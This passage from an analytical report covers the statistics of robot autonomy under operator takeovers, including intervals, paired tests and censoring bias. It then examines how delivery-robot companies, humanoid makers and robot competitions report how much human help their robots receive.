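(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. For 45 successes in 50 attempts, the interval runs from 78.6 to 95.7 percent. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives a wider interval, 72 to 100 percent, for ten successes in ten attempts.

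Many robot studies are this small. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* examined 113 papers on robotic hands, 89 of which tested a physical robot. Nineteen of those 89 did not state the number of trials. Among the papers that gave a count for each task or condition, the most common count was 10 trials. Narrowing the interval to 10 percentage points on either side takes about 100 trials.

Scoring partial progress can reduce the amount of testing needed. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents a method for comparing policies that can use such scores and needs up to 70 percent fewer trials than standard methods. But a good partial score doesn't show that a robot can finish a task alone. One of the policies that Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested flipped a pancake in all 23 attempts but got it onto the plate in only 4, so in a working kitchen someone would have had to step in 19 times.

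A record without any takeovers also has a margin of error. If takeovers come at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in 100 hours is e^(−100λ). This falls to 5 percent when λ is about 0.03, so the record rules out only rates above roughly three per 100 hours. At that rate, the robot would still need help in about a quarter of its ten-hour shifts. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one per 1,000 hours, testers would have to run the robot for about 3,000 hours without a takeover.

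Even then, the claim covers only takeovers, and the operator might have missed some failures. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns against treating the takeover rate of self-driving cars as a measure of safety, because this encourages companies to improve the rate instead of making the cars safer.

### Measuring the assistance gap in pairs

To measure the assistance gap, engineers can run the same policy twice from each starting state, once with an operator who may take over and once without. They should choose the order at random, and the person placing the objects shouldn't know which run comes next.

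Suppose 50 starting states give these results:

| | Succeeds alone | Fails alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Succeeds with an operator | 34 | 13 |
| Fails with an operator | 1 | 2 |

The assisted success rate is 47 in 50, or 94 percent, and the autonomous rate is 35 in 50, or 70 percent. The gap is 24 percentage points, with an approximate 95 percent interval of 11 to 37.

McNemar's test uses only the 14 pairs in which the outcomes differ. If the operator made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 13 to 1 would then be 2 × (1 + 14)/2¹⁴, or about 0.2 percent.

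*LIBERO-MAX* (2026) uses this test on 8,000 pairs of cases to compare how each of 14 policies performs with and without a change to the scene. It includes cases in which the attempt ended before the change. A test of the assistance gap should likewise include attempts in which the operator never took over, or it will exaggerate how much the operator contributes.

The number of pairs needed depends on how often the two outcomes in a pair differ. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* calculates that detecting a 20-point difference takes 57 pairs if outcomes differ in 30 percent of them. By the same formula and at the same rate, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 233.

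### Replaying the moment of takeover

Some robots are too dangerous to test without an operator who can take over. In the worked example with 1,000 attempts, engineers could then tell from the log only that the robot's autonomous success rate is between 40 and 99 percent. They can narrow this range by estimating how the interrupted attempts would have ended.

For Waymo's cars, Schwall and colleagues did this in simulation:

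1. The driving software received the car's position, speed and acceleration from just before the takeover, along with the recorded sensor data, and drove a simulated car from there.
2. The team checked whether the simulated car ever overlapped with the recorded position of another road user.
3. If it did, a model of how people avoid collisions replaced the other road user's recorded movement.
4. Any contact that remained counted as a simulated contact.

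The model matters because other people react to what the car does. Suppose the software would have slowed for a pedestrian who wasn't going to cross, but the operator took over and kept driving. The car behind had no reason to brake. If that car simply repeated its recorded movement in the test, it would hit the back of the slowing car, although its driver would probably have braked.

The team used the software version that was running during each takeover. A newer version drew on lessons from those takeovers, so its results could have been misleading. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) treats neither simulation nor real driving as sufficient alone.

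Simulation is riskier for robot arms, whose success depends on friction and contact. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a policy that succeeded at the same task in 6 of 50 simulated attempts but 47 of 50 physical ones. Engineers can correct for such errors by running some trials both in simulation and on the physical robot. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) shows how to combine a few physical trials with many simulated ones and still get a valid confidence interval. According to the survey, this saves up to a quarter of the physical trials when simulated and physical results agree closely, and none when they are unrelated.

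Physical trials of takeovers have to include attempts in which the operator wanted to step in but didn't. Ordinary logs contain few such attempts.

### Letting chance delay a takeover

On tasks where a failure does no damage, randomly ignoring some of the operator's requests to take over shows how the robot would have done without a rescue. Suppose the operator has two pedals. One is for danger and takes control immediately. The other is for attempts that look likely to fail but aren't dangerous. Software ignores a random one in ten presses of this second pedal and lets the policy continue to the end.

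In the worked example, the operator wants to take over in 590 of 1,000 attempts. If all of these are harmless, the software lets 59 of them continue, and about 10 of those succeed. The estimate of q, the share of taken-over attempts that the policy would have completed, is therefore 17 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 9 to 28 percent. The autonomous success rate is 0.40 + 0.59q, so it lies between about 46 and 57 percent. This range is 11 points wide, compared with 59 points if the software had let none of these attempts continue.

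A short delay is safer but less informative. Some attempts will succeed or fail before the delay ends, but the outcome of the others remains unknown. The outcome is also unknown when someone takes over with the emergency pedal, so engineers should either count those attempts as failures or report a range.

### Why survival estimates go wrong

When a patient leaves a medical study early, researchers know that the patient was well up to that point but not what happened afterward. Statisticians call such an outcome censored. A takeover censors an attempt in the same way, because it hides whether and when the policy would have failed.

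The standard tool for censored data is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. At each time i when a failure occurs, it compares the number of failures dᵢ with the number of attempts nᵢ still under observation. The estimated share of attempts that survive is the product of

1 − dᵢ/nᵢ

over all those times. This assumes that the censored attempts would have gone on to fail at the same rate as the ones still running. Operators violate that assumption because they take over when failure looks near.

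Suppose a robot makes 100 one-minute attempts, 40 of which would fail at 30 seconds without help. An operator anticipates most of the failures and takes over 36 of those 40 at 28 seconds. At 30 seconds, 64 attempts are still running and 4 fail. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the success rate is 1 − 4/64, or 94 percent, although the policy alone would succeed only 60 percent of the time. If the operator had interrupted 36 attempts at random, about 26 of the remaining 64 would have failed, and the estimate would have been close to 60 percent.

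Collecting more data doesn't remove this bias. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) has a related problem with missing data after a takeover. It follows 2,031 cases in which a driver-assistance system disengaged while the car was closing in on the one ahead. In 772 of them, the recording lost track of the car ahead before the conflict had visibly resolved. The paper cautions that these losses may be related to how serious the conflict was, and that its error ranges don't account for any resulting bias.

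The bias also affects programs that learn to predict failure. *Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions* (Dyagilev and Saria, 2015) describes this problem in scores that estimate how ill hospital patients are. Programs often learn these scores from records of which patients later had medical crises. But treatment prevents some crises, so the scores partly reflect how doctors treat patients and become less reliable when treatment changes. A failure detector trained on assisted attempts could similarly learn that a jammed coffee pod is harmless, because an operator always freed it.

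Giving the observed failures more weight, as in the coffee machine example, can correct the bias if the log records what the operator was reacting to, such as how far a part had drifted. In the example with 100 one-minute attempts, the operator left only one in ten failing attempts alone, so each of the 4 observed failures counts as ten and the estimated success rate returns to 60 percent.

The method has strict requirements. *Methodologies for the Emulation of Biomarker-Guided Trials Using Observational Data* lists the main ones for medical studies, including that no unmeasured factor influences both the censoring and the outcome. Every kind of case must also have some chance of remaining uncensored. If the operator always frees a jammed pod, there are no uncensored attempts with a jammed pod to weight. Using a pedal that sometimes does nothing guarantees a few.

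*Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands* warns that the results can be very imprecise. If the log had happened to contain 2 failures instead of 4, the same weights would give a success rate of 75 percent.

### Runs of many hours

*Habilis-β* (2026) tests robots in continuous one-hour runs. Separate attempts that each start from a tidy scene don't show how errors build up over a shift. In the paper's physical task, a humanoid takes an item from each of two bins and drops both into a box moving along a conveyor belt. The team counts an intervention whenever the robot runs out of time or an operator has to stop it, so a robot that stands still can't get a perfect score.

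| Policy | Training data | Tasks per hour | Mean time between interventions | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5 | Standard | 19 | 46 s | 19.6% |
| π0.5 | Free play and continuous demonstrations | 79 | 95 s | 67.5% |
| Habilis-β | The same, with faster movements | 124 | 137 s | 82.7% |

In the continuous demonstrations, a person repeated the task many times without resetting the scene. The large gain for π0.5 fits the evidence that policies trained only from tidy scenes do badly in long runs, but the free play could also explain part of the improvement.

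Time between interventions depends on speed as well as reliability. In simulation, faster movements raised Habilis-β's output from 251 to 573 tasks per hour and left its success rate almost unchanged, at 77 and 79 percent. But the mean time between interventions fell from 72 to 39 seconds, because the robot made more attempts per hour. Researchers should therefore report interventions per task as well as per hour.

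People also helped in ways that these figures don't show separately. They shuffled the items after five interventions in a row, and refilled the bins if they were nearly empty and the robot had failed three times in a row. These rules are reasonable, but the results should include how often people did either.

An hour-long test is enough for a robot that needs help 26 times in that time, as Habilis-β did, but a more reliable robot needs a longer test. The automatic testing system *AutoEval* ran about 850 attempts in 24 hours with three interventions, according to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*. If interventions come at a constant rate, three in a day are consistent with a true average between one every 3 hours and one every 39 hours.

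Runs that end without an intervention have to stay in the data. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025) reports that its robots walked autonomously for over 90 percent of mission time. But the team left out missions without interventions when showing how the time between interventions varied, which makes the typical interval look shorter than it was. A Kaplan–Meier estimate would handle these missions well, provided that they ended for reasons unrelated to the robot's performance, such as reaching the end of the planned route.

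### What an honest results table contains

The following table reports a hypothetical test, with the paired results from above.

| What to report | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Policy | Saved after 100,000 training steps, a point fixed in advance |
| Help during training | Operator controlled 31% of time steps; a person reset every attempt |
| Success | Peg fully inserted and released within 40 seconds |
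| Starting states | 50, spread evenly over 25 × 45 cm, none used in training |
| Success alone | 35/50 (70%, interval 56–81%) |
| Success with an operator | 47/50 (94%, interval 84–98%) |
| Paired outcomes | 13 succeeded only with help, 1 only alone |
| Safety stops | 2, both counted as failures |
| Help between attempts | A person reset the scene every time |
| Continuous run | 8 hours, 410 tasks finished, 9 interventions |
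| Recovery module | None |
| Matched policy trained without an operator | 38/50 alone (76%, interval 63–86%) |
| Training runs per method | 1 |

If the robot has a module that calls for help, the table should also describe the module's detector and the data used to calibrate it, as *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* recommends. Publishing videos of every attempt, as Ankile and colleagues did for their main comparisons, lets readers check the scoring.

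Developers will often leave out the matched policy because it doubles the training work, but the table can't show rescue dependence without it. One training run per method is also too few. In simulation, Ankile and colleagues trained a policy three times with the same method, and the versions succeeded 86, 78 and 82 percent of the time from the same 80 starting states. The matched policies in the table differ by 6 points, which is less than that 8-point spread, so they give no clear sign of rescue dependence, even though the assistance gap is 24 points.

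## What robot makers and competitions report about autonomy

Few published figures on robot autonomy are that detailed. They also measure different things, such as distance driven, attempts completed or robots per operator. Readers can learn a lot from some of them about what the robot can do alone, and almost nothing from others.

### 99.2 percent of the distance

In December 2026, Woowa Brothers, which runs the South Korean delivery app Baemin, announced that its robots in Seoul cover 99.2 percent of their travel distance without human intervention. The figure does not come from a study, and news reports have turned it into different claims. *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026) gives the share of distance in the text but uses "journeys" in the headline. If that were right, staff would help on fewer than one trip in 100. The headline of *A delivery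 robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) instead claims that remote staff steer the robot through every crosswalk, jam and stuck wheel. Rojas takes the Seoul figures from Lee's report, which doesn't mention where staff helped.

The share of distance the robots drive by themselves isn't enough to tell which headline is closer to the truth. The robots deliver up to about 2.5 kilometers from the store. If an average trip is 2 kilometers, 0.8 percent of it is 16 meters, roughly the width of a large road. An operator could steer the robot across one road on every trip, and the robot would still cover 99.2 percent of the distance by itself.

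Lee reports more than 7,000 kilometers of autonomous driving a month. If the robots steer themselves for 99.2 percent of that distance, people would steer them for about 56 kilometers. The number of trips affected depends on how far the operator drives each time.

| Distance driven per takeover | Takeovers per month | Trips with a takeover, if none has two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 m | 3,500 | 100% |
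| 50 m | 1,130 | 32% |
| 200 m | 280 | 8% |
| 2 km (the whole trip) | 28 | 0.8% |

The distance operators drive a robot doesn't reflect all the help it gets. If a robot waits at a crosswalk until an operator checks the traffic and sends it on, the robot still drives every meter itself. A company's log of remote interventions also wouldn't include help from strangers. Rojas cites a study of online videos in which seven pedestrians pushed a delivery robot that was stuck.

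The share also depends on where the delivery ends. Kim Byung-oh, the head of Woowa's robotics laboratory, said in an August interview that customers have to come down to the ground floor to collect their orders (전, 2026, *2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다*). The company wants its robots to ride elevators and deliver to doorsteps, and the share could fall when they do, even if the robots get no worse at driving on sidewalks.

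When the share of distance driven autonomously is this high, rounding hides most of the progress. ETNews' *배민, 새 로봇 인증 취득해 다음달 출격…자율주행 배달 성능도 UP* (2026) put the share at 99 percent in July. If that figure was exact, the rise to 99.2 percent cut the share driven by people by a fifth.

Takeovers per delivery would be more informative. Lee reports that they have fallen to about one-eighth of their initial level, but the company gives only this ratio. The rate could have fallen from eight takeovers per delivery to one, in which case most deliveries might still need help, or from 0.8 to 0.1, in which case at most one in ten would.

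Serve Robotics, a US operator of delivery robots, has announced a similar relative figure. According to Rojas, new navigation software cut its supervisors' interventions by a third. This means the robots need less help than before, but readers can't tell how much they still need without knowing the starting rate.

### One operator for 20 robots

Woowa Brothers also reports that one operator could cover two or three robots when the service began in February 2025 and more than ten in April 2026, and can now cover more than 20 (변, 2026, *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다*).

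This does limit the amount of help. An operator who steers one robot at a time can steer each of 20 robots for at most 5 percent of the time on average, or 42 minutes of a 14-hour service day. Together the 20 robots cover 7,000 kilometers a month, so each covers about 12 kilometers a day, or six trips of 2 kilometers. That leaves up to seven minutes of operator time per trip, which is enough to help on every trip.

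By the same arithmetic, most of the robots are probably standing still at any given moment. At an average of 4 kilometers an hour, 12 kilometers takes three hours, so only about four of the 20 robots would be moving at once. Covering 20 robots is therefore easier than it sounds.

The ratio can also rise without any change in the robots. According to Lee, operators used to watch every robot continuously, but a new monitoring system gives them a task only when a robot needs intervention. That should let one person cover more robots even if each needs as much help as before.

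### Races with and without a remote control

Competition rules can distinguish autonomous robots from remote-controlled ones. At Beijing's first humanoid half marathon, in 2025, nearly every robot had someone running behind it with a remote control, and critics mocked the event as a race for remote-controlled cars. Huxiu's *扔掉遥控器，是具身智能的终极关卡* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, reports that in 2026 the organizers ranked all the robots together but multiplied the times of remote-controlled ones by 1.2, and that about 40 percent of the robots navigated by themselves.

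A remote-controlled robot called Lightning, from the electronics company Honor, crossed the line first in 48 minutes 19 seconds. The multiplier raised its time to 57:59, so another Honor team won with a Lightning that navigated by itself and finished in 50:26. Any multiplier above about 1.04 would have produced the same winner. Under the actual rule, a remote-controlled robot would have had to finish in about 42 minutes to win.

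The multiplier was chosen to encourage teams to enter autonomous robots, not to estimate how the remote-controlled robots would have done alone. The two Lightnings give a better idea of that, since they share a maker and a name, and the one with a human driver took only 4 percent less time. But this compares only speed, in one run by each of two teams. The share of each group that finished would be a more useful measure of dependence on help.

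Huxiu reports that 23 of the 30 events at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games required full autonomy. A year earlier, teams in most events could choose between remote control, partial autonomy and full autonomy. The 100-meter and 400-meter obstacle races still allowed remote control in 2026, again with a multiplier of 1.2.

"Full autonomy" here meant only that nobody steered the robot during the event. An operator still sent the command to start, and teams had built a three-dimensional map of the venue beforehand, which the robots used to find their position to within centimeters. Huxiu notes that success rates close to 100 percent in familiar settings drop markedly in new ones. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, has proposed a tougher standard, under which a robot should complete about 80 percent of spoken or written tasks in 80 percent of unfamiliar places.

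### What developers do with takeovers in their tests

Figure, a US maker of humanoids, tested its robot in 30 homes it had never entered. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) quotes the company's scoring rule, which counts an attempt as failed if a person has to step in for safety. The success rate was 56 percent for a model that had first trained on videos of people, and 9 percent for the same model without that training. The company made these measurements itself, but the 56 percent can be read as an autonomous success rate because a takeover can only lower the score. The company also used one fixed version of the policy for each task in all 30 homes.

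The 16-robot experiment in *Learning while Deploying* is harder to interpret. The robots practiced for four hours, about 60 robot-hours, while operators took over when an attempt needed correcting. Wang and colleagues stored these takeovers like any other experience and gave them the same reward for success, so their critic could in principle rate a mistake highly because the rescue that followed it led to success.

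The team scored two groups of test tasks differently. On four grocery tasks, an attempt succeeded if the robot followed the instruction and finished in time, and the success rate averaged 99 percent. That criterion doesn't mention takeovers. On four long tasks, such as brewing tea, evaluators scored each of five to eight steps. A "fully autonomous success" earned 1 point, a success with a small flaw or one retry earned 0.5, and a failure after several tries earned 0. There was no score for a step completed with a person's help. These step scores averaged 0.91. The paper's headline figure of 0.95 averages them with the grocery success rates.

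With an average score of 0.91 per step, the robot may have completed more or less than 91 percent of the long tasks. If all the lost points came from small flaws and retries, it completed every task. If they all came from failed steps, an eight-step task would average 0.72 failures per attempt. In the worst case, where no attempt has more than one failure, only 28 percent of attempts would have none.

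The figures therefore differ greatly in what they reveal about whole jobs.

| Reported figure | What it counts | Whole jobs done without help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baemin's robots, 99.2% | Distance | Anywhere from 0 to about 99%, if trips average 2 km |
| Figure's robot, 56% | Attempts in unfamiliar homes | 56% |
| Grocery tasks of Wang and colleagues, 99% | Attempts | 99%, if nobody took over during the tests |
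| Long tasks of Wang and colleagues, 0.91 | Steps, with half points | 28 to 100%, for a task with eight steps |

None of these figures shows whether robots come to depend on being rescued, because none is paired with results from a matched policy trained without an operator. Wang and colleagues, however, trained a version of RECAP, the method behind Physical Intelligence's π\*0.6, using only attempts in which the robot acted by itself. It averaged 0.77 on the long tasks. The two methods that also learned from takeovers averaged 0.91 (Wang and colleagues' own method) and 0.73 (HG-DAgger), so the learning algorithm probably mattered more than the operator's presence.

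Larger fleets may make a closer comparison possible. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) trained shared policies on up to 96 robots without additional expert corrections. Repeating the training with the same fleet and algorithm, but with operators allowed to take over, would come close to a matched-training test.

### Is remote help part of the service?

Many companies see nothing wrong with a person standing by. Sacra's *Robots per Operator Drive Delivery Profitability*, based on an interview with two executives of the delivery company Coco Robotics, argues that every autonomous vehicle company has somebody watching. On this view, the number of robots one person can safely cover matters more to the business than fully driverless miles.

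Customers ordering groceries want the order to arrive, so the assisted success rate is the relevant figure for them as long as the company keeps paying for the assistance. Lee reports that 93 percent of about 1,400 robot delivery users in Woowa's internal survey were satisfied.

Makers of home robots give two more reasons for using remote control. It produces training data, and according to Token Runner, the head of the robot maker Zeroth has argued that it will be necessary for safety in homes. Huxiu calls remote control a stage on the way to autonomy. It compares the operator to a coach who sets the tactics while the players decide how to kick the ball, since the robot still controls its own steps and balance. The comparison fits an operator who only chooses the destination better than it fits the half marathon, where Huxiu reports that the operators handled every turn and obstacle.

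The critics object to help that viewers can't see. In October 2026, Token Runner looked at ten promotional videos from six robot makers. Three, all from Figure, were labeled autonomous, and one was partly labeled. Five had no indication either way, and Token Runner couldn't check the tenth. No video indicated when a person was steering. The sample is small, and a missing label doesn't mean someone was steering. Unitree's launch post for its newest humanoid, which had 14.7 million impressions, had no label, although the company marks some other posts as fully autonomous.

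When The Wall Street Journal tested 1X's home robot NEO in October 2025, a voice announced, "I am a remote operator in a different room in the building." The reviewer Marques Brownlee said that everything in the test was remote-controlled, but that 1X had labeled the two scenes in its own video in which the robot acted alone. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, replied that everything the video presented as AI was completely autonomous, and that the company had chosen not to promise anything that didn't already work.

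1X also tells buyers on its website that NEO "works autonomously by default" and that they can schedule a company expert to guide it through chores it doesn't know. That is much clearer than an unlabeled video, but it leaves out how often a household will need the expert. Buyers who don't want a stranger operating a robot in their home can't tell from this whether it will happen once a year or every evening.
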